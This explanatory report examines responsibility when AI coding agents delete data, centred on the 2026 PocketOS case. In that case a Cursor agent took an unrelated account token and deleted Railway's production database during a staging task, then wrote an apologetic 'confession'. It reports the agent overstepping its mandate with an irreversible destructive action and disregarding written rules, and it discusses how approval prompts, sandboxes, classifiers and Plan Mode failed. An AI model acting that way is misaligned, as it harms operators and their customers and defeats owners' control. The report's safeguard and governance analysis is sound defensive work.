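# Agentic AI tools in small software firms: who is responsible when a coding agent deletes customer data

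## How a coding agent gains the power to delete a company's data

A coding agent is an AI model that can run commands and call outside services as well as write code. Small software firms use these agents to build and maintain online services. The agents often run on a developer's own computer, where the keys to the firm's cloud accounts are also stored. An agent that finds one of those keys can delete customers' live data. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that one request deleted the firm's live database and the backups stored with it. Responsibility for such a loss is hard to assign because several companies each supply part of what makes the deletion possible.

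### What happens in a working session

A session begins with a request in ordinary language, such as an instruction to fix a failing test. The agent then works in a loop. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, divides this loop into gathering context, acting and verifying the result. To fix the test, the agent runs the test suite, reads the error output, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits the code and runs the tests again. The output of each step goes back into the model and shapes the next. One request can lead to dozens of actions, none of which the developer picked individually.

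Most of the agent's power comes from the terminal, the window in which developers type commands to a computer. Claude Code can run any command there that the developer could, including one that sends a request over the internet to a cloud account. A setting determines whether the developer must approve each command before it runs or the tool runs it immediately, which is called auto-run. Other settings fall in between. In Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, users can list the commands that run without approval and have a second AI model screen the rest, according to Cursor's *Terminal integration*.

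Approval prompts protect less than they seem to. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article published by Cursor, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. They are promoting a feature that replaces most prompts, so they have a reason to stress this weakness, but the claim is plausible because people often click through cookie banners without reading them.

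Some of a coding agent's mistakes are easier to reverse than others. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can undo a bad edit with a keypress or two. It cannot do the same for a remote database, where the chance of recovery depends on what the host and the operator have set up. Anthropic has acknowledged incidents in which its model was "overeager" and took steps on its own that the user did not intend.

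### Tokens, environments and volumes

The operator, the small firm that runs the agent and sells a service to its own customers, usually rents its servers from a host such as Railway or AWS. People manage the account through a website, while programs use an API, a set of requests that the host's computers accept from other software. To show that it is allowed to make these requests, a program sends an API token, a secret string that works like a password. The host checks the token but has little means of telling who or what is using it. Cloudflare, another hosting company, warns its users that anyone with a token can perform the actions the token authorises.

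Developers often save tokens in files so that scripts can run unattended. An agent that can read such a file can do anything with the token that the developer can. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the agent may by default read files outside the project folder without asking.

The damage a token can do depends on its scope, meaning the actions and resources it allows. Railway's *Public API* lists three types. An account token allows anything its owner can do, a workspace token covers one team's shared workspace, and a project token covers one environment in one project. The types differ in how much they cover, not in whether they allow reading or deleting. Railway now advises agents and scripts to use the narrowest token that does the job, but this helps only if whoever creates the token knows what the job will be.

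An environment is a separate running copy of the service. Production is the live system that customers use, and staging is the copy on which developers test changes. Developers break staging on purpose and rebuild it, so deleting things there is routine. The commands for deleting something in staging and in production can differ only in the identifier of the target. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab writes that a person knows what "staging" and "production" mean even when the API treats them the same, but an agent often does not.

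A database keeps its records on a volume, which Railway's *Using Volumes* describes as persistent storage for a service. Like a disk, a volume keeps its contents when the program restarts. A backup is a further copy from which the operator can restore the data. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, so they can help after a faulty update corrupts some records but not after the volume itself is lost. For that case, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of a common database program, recommends separate exported copies. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a different arrangement for one of its storage products, in which copies sit in a vault independent of the volume and a customer can restore them after losing the original.

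Railway customers had noticed the danger before the PocketOS deletion. One customer, tlonny, often wiped test volumes and found that this also deleted their backups. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny worried about wiping production by accident. Another user replied that protecting the backups seemed impossible.

Storing a backup elsewhere does not protect it if the same credential gives access to both the backup and the original data. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, treats data and backup as a single point of failure whenever one identity can delete both. That ability can be indirect, since an agent with no right to delete a backup might still be able to change the access policy that protects it.

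### Two layers of permission

Two checks limit what an agent can do to a company's data. The tool layer determines what the coding tool lets the agent execute, with or without asking. The account layer determines what the cloud account accepts from any holder of a token. Microsoft's *Run modes*, written for an agent that looks after cloud services, makes the same division. Run modes determine whether the agent asks before acting, permissions determine whether it can reach a resource, and an action has to satisfy both. Microsoft designs both layers of that product. When a small firm combines a coding tool from one company with hosting from another, the layers were not designed together, so the tool maker may not know what the token allows and the host does not know what the developer asked for.

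An invented example shows how a command can pass both. Two people run a firm that sells appointment software to dental practices. One of them asks the agent why the staging database has run out of disk space. The agent confirms that the disk is full and finds an account token in a settings file. The developer created the token months ago for a script that publishes new versions. The agent uses it to list the firm's volumes and finds two, each with a long identifier. It sends a request to delete one so that it can create a larger replacement, but it picks the production volume.

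The command passes the tool layer because the developer has allowed commands that send web requests. It passes the account layer because the token is valid and the account's owner may delete volumes. Both checks work as designed, even though the developer only asked why a disk was full. An approval prompt might not prevent the deletion either. The deletion request that Abdelwahab reprints from the PocketOS case identifies the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and a tired developer could approve a request like that without realising that the volume holds production data.

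*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) distinguishes an agent's mandate from its effective authority. The mandate is what somebody authorised the agent to accomplish, and the evidence for it includes the user's instructions, company policy and any approved exceptions. Effective authority is what the agent can actually do, given its tools, its credentials, the systems it can reach and the controls that really block it. Approving a capability, such as use of the terminal, permits the agent to use it but does not authorise everything the agent can do with it.

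The evidence may indicate that the mandate covers a particular effect, indicate that it doesn't, or leave the matter unknown. Salomon and colleagues want a person to review the unknown cases instead of having them treated as violations. In the dental example, the mandate plainly covers reading disk usage, but whether it covers deleting the staging volume is unknown. Deleting the production volume falls outside the request on any reading, but the agent had effective authority to do it as soon as it could read the token.

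The "CVE" in the title is an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, which typically have an affected version and a supplier who can ship a fix. Salomon and colleagues are concerned with exposures that remain even when every component behaves as documented. No single supplier then has a defect to repair, and anyone trying to assign blame may find no faulty product.

Their field example involves three developers who had turned off approvals because the prompts slowed them down, on machines with credentials that reached production databases. Two of the agents ran a command in production that deletes a whole table. The firm lost nothing because both tables were temporary ones that the developers had just made and planned to rebuild, but no control in place would have distinguished a temporary table from a vital one. The story is anonymised, so outsiders cannot check it, and the three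 researchers work for Bluebear Security, a company that develops security technology for coding agents. They do not estimate how common such set-ups are. The distinction between mandate and authority does not depend on this example, however. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes much the same point from the study of deliberate attacks, which is that a system's permissions can formally authorise a failure that violates the organisation's intent.

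Written instructions do little to limit the damage an agent can do. Jarmak writes that "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius", where blast radius is everything that one mistake can reach. A warning in the prompt may make a bad command less likely, but the agent's token still grants the same access. Anthropic also cautions that instructions from early in a long conversation can get lost when Claude Code condenses the conversation to save space.

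### Five parties and four contracts

Besides the operator and its host, three other parties have a stake in a deletion. The model developer trained the model, the tool maker supplies the coding tool in which the model runs, and the customers are the businesses whose records the operator holds. The usual arrangement looks like this:

| Party | Example | Has a contract with | Has no contract with |
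|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic | Tool maker | Host, operator, customers |
| Tool maker | Anysphere (Cursor) | Model developer, operator | Host, customers |
| Host | Railway | Operator | Model developer, tool maker, customers |
| Operator | PocketOS | Tool maker, host, customers | Model developer |
| Customers | Car rental businesses | Operator | Model developer, tool maker, host |

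Only four of the ten possible pairs among the five parties have a contract covering the service. The model developer sells the tool maker access to its model. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* lists providers of AI models among the "Key Technology Providers" that Anysphere uses to deliver its service, and under Anthropic's *Commercial terms* the business customer must judge where human review of the model's output is appropriate. The operator accepts the tool maker's terms and, separately, the host's. The operator's customers sign only with the operator.

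The tool maker and the host have no contract with each other, which matters most here because their products interact inside the operator's account. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, optional outside services that a user connects to Cursor are subject to their own terms. Neither company has promised the other anything about how an agent will use a token or how an API will respond to one.

One company can be both tool maker and model developer, as Anthropic is for a firm that uses Claude Code. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Grok Build's terminal tool also supports models from Anthropic and Google, according to the same article. The two companies had already built a Grok model together, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. An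 operator that chooses Grok in Grok Build therefore gets the tool and the model from one group.

### Why small firms are exposed, and the governance gap

An account token can do whatever its owner can do, and in a small firm the owner usually has access to everything. Jarmak writes about large organisations, where no single identity crosses all the access boundaries. In a firm of two or three people, the founder who writes the code may also own the cloud account and manage the backups, and a token created under that login has all of those permissions. Often no colleague is assigned to check. This is an inference from how tokens work, not a survey finding about small firms. However, Abdelwahab reports that many of Railway's newer users arrive through an agent and have a much wider range of experience than the platform's designers had in mind.

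Small firms also have little say over the terms. Anysphere can change its standard terms by posting a new version, and a customer who keeps using the product accepts the change. A Master Services Agreement replaces the standard terms for companies that have one, but a firm paying for three seats is unlikely to get changes to either document.

Together, these conditions create a governance gap. A vendor supplies a permission, the contract treats the operator as having chosen it, and nobody is required to check that it matches what the operator meant to allow. In the PocketOS case, Abdelwahab concedes that a narrower token existed, that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious, and that "the path of least resistance" gave more access than the work required. Anysphere's terms make a user who enables automatic execution solely responsible for the consequences, including data loss.

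One fair objection is that the operator created the token, left it on a disk and accepted the tool's settings, and is the only party that can inspect both layers. It may also owe its customers reasonable care over their records, which could amount to a duty to make that check. But that duty is hard to fulfil without knowing what a token allows. Jarmak argues that responsibility should go to whoever has the authority, information, tools and time to change an outcome, and that if the person an organisation holds responsible lacks these, it should either provide them or hold someone else responsible. Jarmak admits that the support for this is thin, consisting of a conceptual paper and interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, but the argument is still useful for examining a particular permission. An operator that creates an account-wide token because the host's process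 obscured how it differs from a narrower one had the authority to choose the narrower token but lacked the information.

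## The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

Car rental firms use PocketOS's software to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicles. Most of what is publicly known about the deletion comes from a long post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put on X on 25 April 2026, while the data was still missing. Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, published its own account three days later, after recovering the data. Crane and Railway agree on what the agent did to the database but disagree on what happened to the backups. Only Crane has described the session that led to the deletion.

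### From a staging task to a deleted volume

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Cursor was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that afternoon for a routine task in the staging environment. The agent hit a credential mismatch, which generally means that one program offers login details that another does not accept, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume.

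Crane does not explain how deleting a volume could fix a login problem. Some database programs save their password on the volume the first time they start and ignore later changes to the settings, so developers with a disposable test database often wipe the volume and start again. The deletion may have been this ordinary staging fix applied to production, but neither company has confirmed this.

The agent needed an API token to delete the volume. Crane writes that it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where its services appear, and Crane says the firm did not know the token could also delete volumes. Information Age reported that Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", to critics on X who said PocketOS had given the agent too much access.

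The agent then sent Railway a single volumeDelete request with the volume's identifier. Railway's API carried it out immediately, without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, and the backups listed under it also disappeared from PocketOS's account.

It is still unclear how a staging task reached a production volume. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared a volume identifier. It may simply have picked the wrong identifier, or one identifier may have covered storage in both environments, in which case the storage setup was partly at fault. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab, who wrote Railway's account, settles the point. Crane also does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so it is unclear whether a person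 had a chance to stop the request.

The agent used Railway's general API, the same one ordinary scripts use. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* mistakenly calls it Railway's API for AI agents. Railway has a separate service that lets AI tools manage projects, which it had promoted on X the day before the deletion. Crane criticises that service at length, but the request he reprints did not go through it.

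### Saturday morning at the rental firms

PocketOS got its software running again from a three-month-old copy of the database. Crane does not say where the firm had kept this copy. Rental firms could log in, but the reservations they had taken since about late January were missing.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, linked calendars and confirmation emails. A payment record shows who paid and how much, but it may not show which car the person booked or when they will return it, so somebody has to match the payment to a calendar entry or an email by hand.

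Firms that had joined PocketOS within the previous 90 days were missing from the restored database, but Stripe still had their accounts and kept billing them. Crane expected sorting this out to take weeks.

He does not say how many rental firms the deletion affected, how many rentals they lost or what the disruption cost. Information Age relies on his description and does not quote a rental firm. His description is believable, since a three-month-old copy cannot contain the previous week's bookings. However, anyone claiming compensation would need figures that nobody has published.

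### The recovery

Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions in a public message on X within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Crane posted on Sunday that he had been in touch with Cooper and that Railway had recovered the data, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Crane said Cooper got it restored within 30 minutes, and Cooper gave ABC the same figure, counting from when the two connected. Computing reports that the whole wait was two days.

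Railway spent only half an hour of the wait restoring data. If it had started on Friday afternoon, the rental firms would probably have had their reservations back before they opened on Saturday. The delay turned the deletion into a weekend of manual work. Crane could not start the restore himself, and he complained that Railway had not published how quickly it would recover a customer's data.

It is hard to tell when Cooper learned of the problem. In his Saturday post, Crane quotes a reply from Cooper saying that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Later in the post, Crane complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. After the recovery, Crane said that Cooper had stepped in as soon as he found out. Cooper may have seen the first message without realising that customers were stranded, but neither man has explained the sequence.

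Crane called his post a 30-hour timeline, and about 30 hours had passed when he wrote it. By then PocketOS was already running on the old copy, and the recent records stayed missing until Sunday. Some press reports describe a 30-hour outage, but the figure does not measure how long the software was down or how long the data was missing.

### Whether the backups were destroyed

Crane wrote on Saturday that deleting the volume had also deleted its backups. This was reasonable, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab instead says that the request set off a cascading delete, in which removing one record also removes the records that depend on it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard.

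Both descriptions could be partly right, because a hosting company can store its list of backups separately from their contents. An entry can then disappear from the list while the data survives. Abdelwahab also writes that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who haven't set up their own, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost.

Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used to restore PocketOS. Cooper mentioned both kinds of backup in a statement to ABC but did not specify which one Railway used. If Railway used the disaster backups, Crane may have been right that the ordinary ones were gone. Only Railway can inspect its own storage, and it has a commercial interest in saying the backups were hidden rather than deleted, since that would worry other customers less. The recovery proves that some recent copy survived, so Crane was wrong on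 Saturday that the last three months of reservations were gone. His mistake was understandable, because he could not see or use any recent copy and Railway had not told him that one existed.

The accounts also do not establish how much data came back. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reports more cautiously that Railway restored the data "apparently in full". In the posts that the press quoted, Crane confirmed the recovery but did not say that every record returned. Hosts usually make backups at intervals, so a restored copy can lack data from the last few hours before a deletion. The rental firms may also have entered new bookings into the old copy over the weekend, and PocketOS would then have had to merge these with the recovered records. Neither company has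 described any such merge or said when Railway made the copy it restored.

The main claims about the case have different degrees of support:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| One request deleted the production volume, using a token from the developer's machine | Crane and Railway |
| The token gave far more access than managing domains required | Crane and Railway |
| Railway restored the data about 30 minutes after Crane and Cooper connected | Crane and Railway |
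| The agent was working on staging and met a credential mismatch | Crane only |
| PocketOS did not know the token could delete volumes | Crane only |
| Rental firms had no records of arriving customers | Crane only |
| The ordinary backups only looked unavailable | Railway only |
| All of the data came back | Railway, with Crane confirming a recovery |

Crane was also mistaken in writing that Railway's tokens could not be limited by environment or resource, because its project tokens already were.

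### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action, and he took the title of his post from the reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action that nobody requested, and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane treats this as an admission and calls it "the agent on the record, in writing".

The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model generates a reply from the text it is given, which by then would have included the command, its result and a question from a founder who had just lost his database. Another model that had never touched the database could write much the same confession from the same conversation. The confession therefore does not show that the model had access to whatever led it to run the command.

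The confession also overstates the case against the agent. In it, the agent cites a rule against running destructive git commands without an explicit request. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a deletion request to a hosting company is not a git command, so the rule's wording does not cover deleting the database, though its purpose arguably does. The agent still wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. The confession reads more like an apology than a careful account of what went wrong.

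Claude apologised in a similar way after a different accident. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how Claude deleted William Baude's syllabus and lecture notes while checking page numbers, then told him he was right to be angry and blamed its own carelessness. The apology was polite, but it does not help anyone find the fault.

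Some of the agent's statements about the deletion can be checked. *Bad Vibes* (Alvim, 2026), a blog post that blames Crane, is therefore too dismissive when it argues that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking on a keyboard can. A log of the session would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up which environment the volume belonged to. It might also contain reasoning that the model wrote before sending the request, which would be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. Crane published the command and the reply but not the log. The Verge advised readers to treat the details with caution because some came from the chatbot.

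Railway's account does not fill this gap. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step, but this presumably comes from Crane, since Railway received only the request and could not see the session in Cursor. The missing log matters much more for claims that the model or the coding tool was at fault than for criticism of Railway's API, because Railway itself confirms what the API did.

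### After the recovery

On Saturday Crane was "appalled" by Railway's response and suggested that other customers reconsider using Railway. Once the data was back, he wrote that he had always loved its tools and wanted to help improve them. He also told ABC that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would keep using it every day, though he had thought PocketOS was protected.

Railway accepted part of the blame. In the statement Leib quotes, Cooper said the deletion happened when a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token called an old part of the API that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. By this account, the customer was responsible for the agent and the token, and Railway for the missing delay. Within days, Railway changed the API so that customers could undo a deletion for 48 hours, and also delayed the deletion of backups. Cooper said Railway was also working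 with Crane on other improvements, all of which were in development before the incident.

ABC asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. As of late April, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either about its part in the deletion, which left Crane's criticism of Cursor unanswered. Crane cites Cursor's documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production. He also cites an earlier failure of Plan Mode, a setting meant to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. He writes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits. Anysphere could have said whether either protection was active in Crane's session and, if so, why it did not stop the request.

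Public records of the case are unreliable on who did what. ABC's report confuses the tool maker with the host by calling Cursor a Railway product. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers of the system and PocketOS and Crane as those who deployed it. Its description mentions Railway, whose API carried out the deletion, but the database does not list Railway as a developer or deployer. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in an automated monitor with AI-generated text, files the case under real estate and reports significant data loss without mentioning the recovery.

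In his Saturday post, Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel and was documenting everything. No lawsuit or settlement over the deletion has become public, though the companies could have settled privately. Tom's Hardware mentioned no legal action when it recalled the case in its report on Baude. Crane's post does not mention refunds or credits for the rental firms, and Cooper's statement does not mention a payment to PocketOS. The recovery also reduced the losses anyone could sue over. Losing three months of records could have put a small company out of business, but the remaining losses were probably two days of disruption, the hours spent rebuilding bookings and any rentals that fell through.

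## Which defaults and settings could have stopped it, and who controlled them

At least six safeguards could have stopped the PocketOS deletion or made it easy to undo. Cursor provided a check before the agent ran a command, and it let PocketOS add written rules for the agent. PocketOS decided where to keep its token and which of Railway's token types to create. Railway decided how quickly a deletion took effect, and both PocketOS and Railway had some control over the backups. The table shows these safeguards as they were in April 2026. A sandbox is an environment where a command runs without full access to the computer or the internet.

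| Safeguard | Vendor's default | What PocketOS could change | What PocketOS could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or sandboxing | Cursor asked first, or ran commands in a sandbox without internet access | It could demand approval every time or turn all checks off | Cursor warned users never to turn all checks off |
| Written rules | Cursor gave the agent general instructions | It could add its own rules, and scripts that block chosen commands | Models sometimes ignore instructions |
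| Secret storage | Cursor let the agent read files without asking | It could keep the token off the machine | The agent could read its files |
| Token scope | Railway's tokens allowed every kind of action within their area | It could choose a token for a smaller area | An account token covered all of its resources |
| Delayed deletion | Railway allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion in its dashboard and no time in its API | Nothing | Railway's API documentation called the deletion permanent |
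| Separate backups | Railway's scheduled backups were optional and disappeared with the volume | It could export copies to another company | Railway warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups |

The missing delay is the only item that PocketOS had no power to change.

### Approval and sandboxing in Cursor

In April 2026 Cursor had three run modes. Ask Every Time required a person to approve each command, while Run Everything ran all commands without approval. Run in Sandbox let commands start immediately but stopped them from using the internet or changing files outside the project folder. Sandboxed commands could still read files elsewhere on the computer. Users could also keep an allowlist of commands that ran immediately and outside the sandbox. Cursor's *Terminal* describes these modes as of 10 May, and the earliest later revision Cursor lists is dated 22 May. A reply in *'Composer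 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, an April thread on Cursor's user forum, names the same three modes and recommends the sandbox.

Cursor's documentation is inconsistent about which mode was the default. According to *Terminal*, commands ran automatically in the sandbox. According to *Agent Security*, from the same day, terminal commands needed the user's approval. The difference hardly matters for the PocketOS deletion, because the request had to reach Railway over the internet, and the sandbox blocked internet access by default. Allowing Cursor's standard list of approved sites would not have let the request through either, since Railway's address is not on the list. The command would have failed, and Cursor would then have asked the user whether to skip it, run it without restrictions, or run it and add it to the allowlist.

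If PocketOS had kept the default settings and Cursor had worked as documented, somebody would have seen the request before it ran. Somebody may have seen it and clicked "Run" without taking in what the command did. PocketOS may instead have chosen Run Everything, or put curl, the program that sent the request, on the allowlist, which is easy to do because developers use curl constantly. Or Cursor may have failed to enforce its own settings. PocketOS's run mode is not publicly known, so outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

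Crane does seem to have disclosed one setting. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quotes a post on X in which Crane wrote that the agent was not autonomous and was in Plan Mode. Another commenter did not believe him. If Crane is right, Cursor failed badly. Plan Mode, which is separate from the run modes, is meant to prevent this kind of action, and it had a known bug.

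Two other Cursor protections did not apply because a Railway volume is not a file on the developer's computer. File-Deletion Protection stops the agent from automatically deleting files, and External-File Protection stops it from automatically creating or modifying files outside the project. Even on the developer's computer, External-File Protection does not cover terminal commands, which is a known issue according to a reply in *Critical incident*, a forum thread about an agent that deleted a user's Documents folder.

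Cursor changed the modes a month after the PocketOS deletion. On 22 May it stopped offering Ask Every Time to new users, and on 29 May it made a mode called Auto-review the recommended default. Auto-review still runs commands in the sandbox when it can. If a command needs more access, a small AI model called a classifier determines whether it is allowed.

Auto-review is arguably a step backwards for a command like the one at PocketOS. Under the April defaults, Cursor should have asked a person to approve it. Under Auto-review, a person sees the request only if the classifier blocks it and the agent still tries to go ahead. The classifier may be better than a tired developer at spotting the word "volumeDelete", but it also has to judge whether a deletion suits the task, and Cursor concedes that the classifier makes mistakes.

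Some users switched to Auto-review by accident because Cursor's prompt to approve a single command included a pre-ticked box that changed their run mode for everything. A user complained in another forum thread, *Run mode not respected*, and the reply conceded that the design was not clear enough about consent. Small firms are poorly placed to catch such changes. In May, only customers on Cursor's Enterprise plan could control these settings for all their developers at once, so in a smaller firm each developer's choice stood.

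### "Destructive Guardrails" and written rules

Crane mainly complains that Cursor did not deliver the "Destructive Guardrails" it advertised. That phrase does not appear in the May versions of *Terminal* or *Agent Security*. In the sentence Crane quotes, the guardrails "can" stop dangerous commands, so it is unclear whether they are on by default. The phrase may refer to hooks, which are scripts that a firm writes to inspect the agent's commands and reject dangerous ones. A hook at PocketOS could have rejected any command containing "volumeDelete", but someone would first have had to know that Railway's API had such a command and that the agent might obtain a token for it.

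Cursor's security pages made more modest claims, and a founder who read them would have learned that the protections could fail. In October 2025, Cursor's *Agent Security* called its guardrails, including manual approval of sensitive actions by default, the "primary protection" in its products. The May 2026 version warned that the allowlist was "not a security guarantee" and that users should never choose Run Everything. By September, Cursor described its run modes as best-effort guardrails, not a hard security boundary.

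The Daily WTF, a website that collects stories of software failures, argues that Cursor's documentation was explicit and that people like the PocketOS team turn the protections off. It offers no evidence that PocketOS did. It also relies on Cursor's rule for outside services connected through MCP, a standard for linking AI tools to other software, but the agent sent its request from the terminal, where different rules applied.

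PocketOS had written rules for the agent. In its confession, the agent quoted one, in capitals, that told it never to guess. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane treats the agent's disregard of such rules as a failure of Cursor's safeguards. However, Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* now calls rules "suggestions, not guarantees" and recommends hooks for any requirement that the agent must follow. Later in his post, Crane similarly argues that enforcement should come from the API and the token system.

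A rule against guessing is also hard to follow because the agent has to detect when it is guessing, as a Hacker News commenter said of PocketOS's instructions. A rule like "never send requests to Railway" would have been easier to follow, though the agent could have broken that too.

### Where the token was and what it allowed

Users could list files for Cursor's agent to skip, but Cursor now warns that this list is not a security boundary. In October 2026, Cursor added a setting, off by default, that makes the agent ask before reading anything outside the project folder. That setting might have protected PocketOS if the token was outside the folder, but Crane does not specify where it was. The Daily WTF assumes it was in the firm's source code, which may be wrong.

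PocketOS could have avoided the problem by deleting the token after each change to its domains and creating another when it needed one, instead of leaving the token on the machine. Crane writes that the firm would never have stored the token if it had known what the token allowed, so his defence depends on how clear Railway was about the token's scope.

Railway accepts OAuth credentials as well as account, workspace and project tokens. OAuth is the system behind "Log in with Google" buttons, in which a user approves what an outside program may do. Abdelwahab confirms that the token at PocketOS was an account token.

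| Credential | What it covers | Could the agent have used it to delete the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach | Yes, and this is what PocketOS had |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if the database was in that workspace |
| Project token for production | The production environment of one project | Yes |
| Project token for staging | The staging environment of one project | Probably not, unless the environments shared the volume |
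| OAuth | Whatever the user approved | Only if the user had approved enough access |

Railway customers could limit where a token worked but not what it did there. Abdelwahab admitted that Railway made the right token hard to identify, but he should have admitted this too. The token in this case was for managing custom domains, which a firm mostly needs in production, and a project token for production can also delete production volumes. The Daily WTF points this out, though it is otherwise hard on Crane. A project token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but it would have saved this database only if the domains had belonged to a different project or environment.

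Months before the deletion, a customer, mariocodesforfun, asked on Railway's forum whether the API offered read-only access. Another customer later added that a read-only token would give some peace of mind when using Railway with AI agents. By August 2026, Railway's OAuth system had separate access levels for viewers, members and administrators, but its guidance still distinguished tokens for scripts only by the area they cover. According to Railway's *Access groups*, a newer feature that limits which projects each team member can see does not narrow what those tokens can reach.

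Crane could have learned from Railway's documentation that his token was powerful. In August 2025, the *Public API Reference* stated that a token not tied to a team would "have access to all your resources" and told customers not to share it. The passage does not mention deletion, but a careful developer would assume that full access includes it.

The page where customers create tokens is less helpful. Railway now says that customers get an account token by selecting "No workspace" from a menu. That could easily sound like less access than choosing a workspace, but an account token gives the most access Railway offers. Crane was not the only one confused by the token types. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, from around January 2026, jjao had been using a workspace token without realising that it differed from an account token. Railway's staff replied that the task required an account token,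 so even a customer who understood the types sometimes had to use the most powerful one.

Railway has since misjudged what one of its own credentials could access. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, describe an attack that October in which an intruder took a credential from the servers that build customers' software. Railway had intended it only for build work, but another internal system accepted it too. The intruder then decrypted stored settings from as many as 100,000 customer workspaces. It is hard to call a small customer reckless for a mistake that Railway's own engineers also made. On 21 October Railway cancelled every user's tokens in response, so any account token forgotten on a developer's disk before then no longer works.

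### The missing 48-hour delay

When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website for managing an account, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it (a "soft delete") and emailed the customer a link to restore it. When a program deleted a volume through the API, Railway erased it immediately. Customers therefore had less protection when a program deleted a volume, even though a program could act in seconds without anyone watching.

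Another Railway customer had already lost a database this way, 11 days before PocketOS did. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes a database that would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place. On 13 April antjanlaban deleted one of them through the API, and it turned out to be the one with the production data. When antjanlaban asked whether Railway had a snapshot or backup from before the deletion, a Railway employee, sam-a, replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

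At least one person at Railway therefore understood the danger and knew that a customer had lost a production database because of it. The reply has no exact date, but it probably came before the PocketOS deletion, because it describes the API as it worked before Railway changed it in the last week of April, and support staff usually answer such a plea within a few days. antjanlaban does not mention an AI agent, so this was apparently a human mistake, which suggests that customers could lose data through this API without being careless with AI.

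The thread is also hard to reconcile with the PocketOS recovery. Sam-a did not mention Railway's disaster backups in the thread, which closed automatically without a recovery. Support staff may not have known that they could use those backups for a single customer. Railway may also have tried harder for PocketOS because Crane's post had drawn so much attention. Or antjanlaban may have recovered the data through a second thread that sam-a mentions.

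Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the customer. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because most cloud APIs have nothing like this and treat a valid credential as proof of intent. A Hacker News commenter adds that an agent would answer "yes" to a question from the API. A text message would avoid that problem, but it would also halt scripts that routinely delete test volumes.

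A delay works better because it doesn't rely on the agent reconsidering, and scripts can run unchanged. Hacker News commenters say other hosts have comparable protections. AWS lets customers mark some resources as protected, so deleting one takes an extra request, and Google's database service can keep backups for some days after a customer deletes the database. I would trust the retained backups more, because an agent with enough access could also send the extra request.

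Railway chose the delay, giving the API the same 48-hour undo as the dashboard. It confirmed the grace period in a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* The delay helps only customers who notice a deletion within those two days. PocketOS noticed within minutes, but a firm that lost a rarely used archive before a long weekend might not notice in time.

### Backups that PocketOS controlled

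Railway lets customers schedule daily, weekly and monthly backups, which it keeps for 6, 27 and 89 days respectively. Its warning that wiping a volume deletes all of them is in a list of caveats at the end of the page. The page is short, and a firm that kept all its business data in one database had good reason to read it, though Crane calls the warning "buried". The warning was still on the page in December 2026, despite the new delay.

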